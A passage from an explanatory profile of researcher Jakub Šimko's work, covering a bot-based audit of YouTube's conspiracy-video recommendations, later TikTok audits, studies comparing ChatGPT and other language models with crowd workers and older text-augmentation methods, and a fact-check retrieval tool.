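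1. It logged in to an account with no watch history, saved the videos on the home page and ran five searches, such as "9/11 conspiracy".
2. It watched the 40 promoting videos in random order, for up to 30 minutes each, and saved the recommendations beside each one. After every second video it repeated the searches, waiting 20 minutes after each query so that one search would not affect the next.
3. It watched the 40 debunking videos in the same way.
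4. It deleted its history, so that the account was ready for another run.

The team did ten runs per topic, or 50 in all, because in a trial identical bots had shared only about 70% of their recommendations. Clearing the history let the team reuse accounts. Every account belonged to a fictional 30-year-old American of unstated gender. Together the bots watched 3,951 videos and came across 17,405 unique videos.

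Five annotators from the team labelled 2,914 of these by hand. They labelled all the search results, plus the recommendations beside the first two videos of a run and the last two of each phase. A video scored 1 if it promoted the theory, −1 if it debunked or mocked it, and 0 if it took no side. The annotators found that 244 videos promoted misinformation, 628 debunked it and 1,829 were not about misinformation. On a set of videos from an earlier audit, the annotators' agreement was 0.815, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After that, one person labelled each video and a colleague checked the difficult cases.

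For recommendations, the researchers averaged the labels. For search results, they gave more weight to videos near the top, since users see those first. In a list of *n* results, they counted the first *n* times and the last once, then divided the total by *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If a search returns a promoting, a neutral and a debunking video in that order, the score is (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33, and in the reverse order it is about −0.33.

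### Into the bubble and out again

The average scores for the top ten recommendations changed as follows. A higher score means more misinformation.

| Topic | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemical trails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat Earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

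After the bots watched conspiracy videos, their recommendations became significantly worse on two topics, 9/11 and vaccines. The share of recommended videos that promoted conspiracy theories rose from 14% to 43% for 9/11 and from 2% to 13% for vaccines, though "bubble" is a strong word for the vaccine result. The moon landing score moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, but not significantly.

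The bots did not get into a bubble in search. Their average search score improved slightly after the promoting videos, from −0.39 to −0.42.

After the debunking videos, recommendations improved significantly on every topic except the moon landing, and Tomlein and colleagues concluded that a user can burst the bubble this way. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the recommendations were those shown beside the video that was playing. That was a conspiracy video at the end of the first phase and a debunking video at the end of the second, and YouTube may well suggest videos similar to the one playing, whatever the user watched before. The home page would have given a cleaner test, but the team didn't label its videos because they were too numerous and varied. Search results don't depend on what is playing, and they improved significantly only for vaccines between the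 ends of the two phases.

The evidence for getting into a bubble doesn't have this problem, since the bots were watching promoting videos at both measurements.

The researchers designed the study to be compared with a mid-2019 audit by Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra. They expected to find less misinformation because YouTube had since promised to act against harmful conspiracy theories. Overall, they found no significant change in search or recommendations. Moon landing recommendations had improved, but vaccine results were worse in both search and recommendations. Of the videos that YouTube lined up to play next on the vaccine topic, 77% debunked misinformation in 2019 and 19% did in 2021.

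The researchers suspected that changes in content explained most of the differences, so the results don't necessarily mean that YouTube had changed its algorithm for the worse. The pandemic had brought many new videos about vaccines, and a new Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its name also turned up in the results. The figures describe YouTube in March 2021, not today.

### Auditing since 2021

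Audits of social media algorithms go out of date quickly and are expensive to repeat. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make repeating them cheaper. Šimko, the third author, presented the paper at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness on 1 July 2025, according to KInIT's *D5.3 Dissemination, communication, exploitation and clustering report* (2026). The proposal is to build a simplified model of users, content and the interactions between them that doesn't depend on any one platform. Experts could use the model to write an audit scenario once and apply it to several platforms, and software could predict what a simulated user would do next. This is a position paper, and it does not test the proposal.

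The AI-Auditology project put parts of the plan into practice between August 2024 and June 2026. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes the project's bots, which react to what TikTok or YouTube Shorts shows them instead of working through fixed lists of videos, as the bots in the 2021 audit did. Software transcribes a video's speech, a language model labels the topic and sometimes the stance, and another component decides whether to watch, like, bookmark or skip. This has to happen within seconds because lingering on a 15-second clip counts as a sign of interest.

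KInIT illustrates the method with two TikTok studies from 2026, but Šimko is not an author of either. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts, which encountered more than 80,000 videos. They found that TikTok tended to steer users interested in subjects such as vaccines or climate change towards neutral content. They also found that it reinforced users' interest in US politics and favoured videos opposed to the right.

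In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired simulated minors with adults who had the same interests. EU law forbids tailoring formal advertisements to minors, and TikTok did not do so. It did tailor other commercial videos to them, such as influencers' promotions, five to eight times more strongly than it tailored formal advertisements to adults. The study also won a best paper award at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

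### Language models in place of the crowd

Šimko's other main line of work at KInIT goes back to his doctorate, when he looked for cheap ways to get useful data from people. With Ján Čegiň and Peter Brusilovsky of the University of Pittsburgh, he has studied whether a language model can provide such data instead.

They worked mostly on text classification, in which a program sorts texts into categories. A bank's chatbot, for example, has to recognise that "When do you open?" and "What are your hours?" are the same request. To learn this, it needs many wordings of each request. Text augmentation supplies them by generating variants of the texts already in a training set. Researchers used to pay crowd workers to write the variants.

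In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023), Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky repeated a 2020 crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT in place of the workers. They used the same 30 starting sentences, three for each of ten banking requests, and asked ChatGPT for five paraphrases at a time. In some rounds they banned overused words, as the original study had done to make people more inventive.

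One of the authors checked all the paraphrases by hand and found that every one kept its meaning, although about 5% were oddly formal, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" ChatGPT also used a larger vocabulary than the crowd (1,218 different words against 946 when no words were banned), and its sentences varied more in structure. It was less good at following the ban. With six banned words, it used at least one of them in 331 of 1,950 paraphrases.

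The researchers then trained classifiers on each kind of data and tested them on sentences from five existing datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy with crowd data | Accuracy with ChatGPT data |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| ATIS (flights) | 79.5% | 87.6% |
| Liu | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| CLINC150 | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| Snips | 98.9% | 99.1% |

ChatGPT's data did clearly better on three datasets and about equally well on Liu and Snips. Each paraphrase cost about 1/600 as much as a worker's, not counting the time the author spent checking.

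This result may overstate how useful ChatGPT's paraphrases are, because the model might have seen the test datasets during training. It also never replaced a name with an alternative, such as "New York" with "NY", as people naturally do. The results depended heavily on the choice of model, since the open model Falcon-40B produced only 2,897 usable paraphrases out of 5,850 in the rounds without banned words. Čegiň, Šimko and Brusilovsky recommended using ChatGPT to supplement human writers, not to replace them fully.

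### When the older methods are good enough

In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) compared LLMs with older automatic methods, such as translating a sentence into another language and back, or having a small language model insert extra words that fit the context. This is a harder test for LLMs than beating crowd workers on price, because crowd workers are expensive. The researchers used six English datasets and varied the number of original examples, the number of generated variants and the classifier, training classifiers 267,300 times in total. They presented the paper at the NAACL conference in 2025.

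Paraphrasing was the best method that used a large model, and word insertion was the best older method. In most comparisons, the difference between them was not statistically significant. Paraphrasing had the largest advantage with 5 to 20 original examples per category, where it raised accuracy by 2% to 17% relative to word insertion in the cases where it helped. With 30 or more, the gain shrank to between 0.5% and 6%. The gain was also smallest for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three classifiers and probably the one a developer would choose.

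Generating 15 variants for each of 100 examples per category cost about $5 with a large model and $0.30 with word insertion. The large model also produced nearly three times the carbon emissions. The researchers concluded that large models are worth the extra cost only when examples are scarce. Few people would worry about a difference of under $5 for a single small dataset, but the ratio matters more to someone generating data on a large scale. The figures reflect 2024 prices for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

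### Languages with little data

If large models help most when examples are scarce, they should be especially useful for low-resource languages. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 11 languages, including Welsh, Azerbaijani, Telugu and Slovenian, but not Slovak. Šimko wrote the study with Čegiň and two researchers from the German institute that is also a partner in lorAI. They presented it at the EMNLP conference in Suzhou, and *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) cites it.

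Here the team had four open models write new examples from scratch instead of paraphrasing old ones. The models produced 100 examples per category for three tasks: recognising a request, sorting texts by topic, and telling positive from negative opinions. The team tried helping them with a description of the category, ten real examples in English or in the target language, or a second pass in which the models discarded their own bad examples. The researchers then trained a small multilingual classifier on the generated examples and compared it with one trained on 100 real examples per category.

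Ten examples in the target language plus the second pass generally worked best. With the best method for each task, classifiers trained on generated data scored lower on F1, a 100-point accuracy measure, than those trained on real data, by about five points for requests, seven for opinions and ten for topics. The gap varied widely between languages. It was 3.1 points for German but 11.5 for Welsh, so the method works least well for the languages that need it most. In Welsh and Azerbaijani, generated examples also stopped helping after 50 or 60 per category, while adding real ones generally kept improving the classifier. A developer with a small budget would probably still benefit from paying some native speakers for real examples.

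### Tools for fact-checkers

False claims tend to come back in new wording or another language, and fact-checkers waste time on claims that somebody has already checked. *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022), a study Šimko co-wrote on European fact-checkers, identified searching existing fact-checks as one of the most important problems for those in Central and Eastern Europe.

*A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues, 2025), with Šimko as the last of five authors, describes a tool that takes a social media post and finds the most similar fact-checks in a database covering more than 80 languages. A language model then removes the irrelevant ones, summarises the rest and suggests whether the post is true.

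In tests on 1,000 posts in ten languages, including Slovak, the model used in the tool removed 91% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also about 20% of the relevant ones. A fact-checker who relied on it would sometimes repeat work that a colleague had already done. The verdicts are even less reliable. The best model scored 63 out of 100 on F1 when deciding whether posts were true, false or unverifiable, compared with 27 without the retrieved fact-checks. Five journalism students and an academic tried the tool and gave most features between 3.5 and 4 out of 5. No professional fact-checkers took part because none were available in time.

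### What he says about disinformation

Šimko gave his fullest public account of the subject in an undated interview with KInIT, probably from 2025 because it looks back on the institute's first five years. He says that in 2014 very few people thought disinformation, propaganda or online radicalisation mattered much. The events of 2016 brought more attention, but public institutions still did little, which he thinks is partly true even now. He gives the European Commission some credit for starting to treat the problem as a threat to democracy.

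In Šimko's view, people who spread hate became more aggressive and learned to exploit social media. He describes the effect on users as extremely slow. Someone who was open to everyone ten years ago can absorb hostile stories a little at a time and become what he calls "crypto-radicalised". Such a person would never do anything violent, but voices extreme opinions without recognising them as extreme. Šimko says this is directly connected to the platforms' algorithms.

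His own audit supports only part of that claim. It showed that watching conspiracy videos can bring a user more of them, at least on some topics. But the bots had no opinions to change, and the runs for each topic took about five days on average, so the audit can't show that recommendations radicalise people over a decade. Tomlein and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers consider people's own biases more important than algorithms.

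Šimko has regularly discussed filter bubbles in the media. KInIT's *Jakub Šimko on disinformation bubbles on the JOJ24 Podcast* (2023) announced a February conversation about how such bubbles form and whether anyone can escape one. The audit suggests that people may be able to. KInIT's undated notice about another interview, *Jakub Šimko on disinformation algorithms and AI solutions for the future*, said researchers had proved that social networks such as YouTube were "very weak" at preventing the spread of misinformation. This wording is KInIT's and not necessarily his, and it goes further than the data. The audit covered only YouTube, where search results leaned towards debunking from the start on all five topics.

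The papers he co-wrote are more measured about the platforms themselves. In the 2021 audit, he and his co-authors objected that companies mostly assess their own progress against misinformation and are reluctant to give independent researchers the data to check it. The 2025 position paper was likewise meant to help regulators and auditors oversee the platforms.

He has said less on record about generative AI, and doesn't mention it in the KInIT interview. In the 2023 ChatGPT paper, he and his co-authors warn that language models could replace people in some of the small tasks crowdsourcing depends on. They cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers were already using such models. In April 2026, a Slovak linguistics institute invited him to give a lecture on the role of AI in spreading disinformation.

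Šimko told KInIT that his team has always been "only one part of the picture", because its members develop methods for processing text and online content and leave the study of particular false stories to fact-checkers and government communicators. He sees his job as making their work easier.
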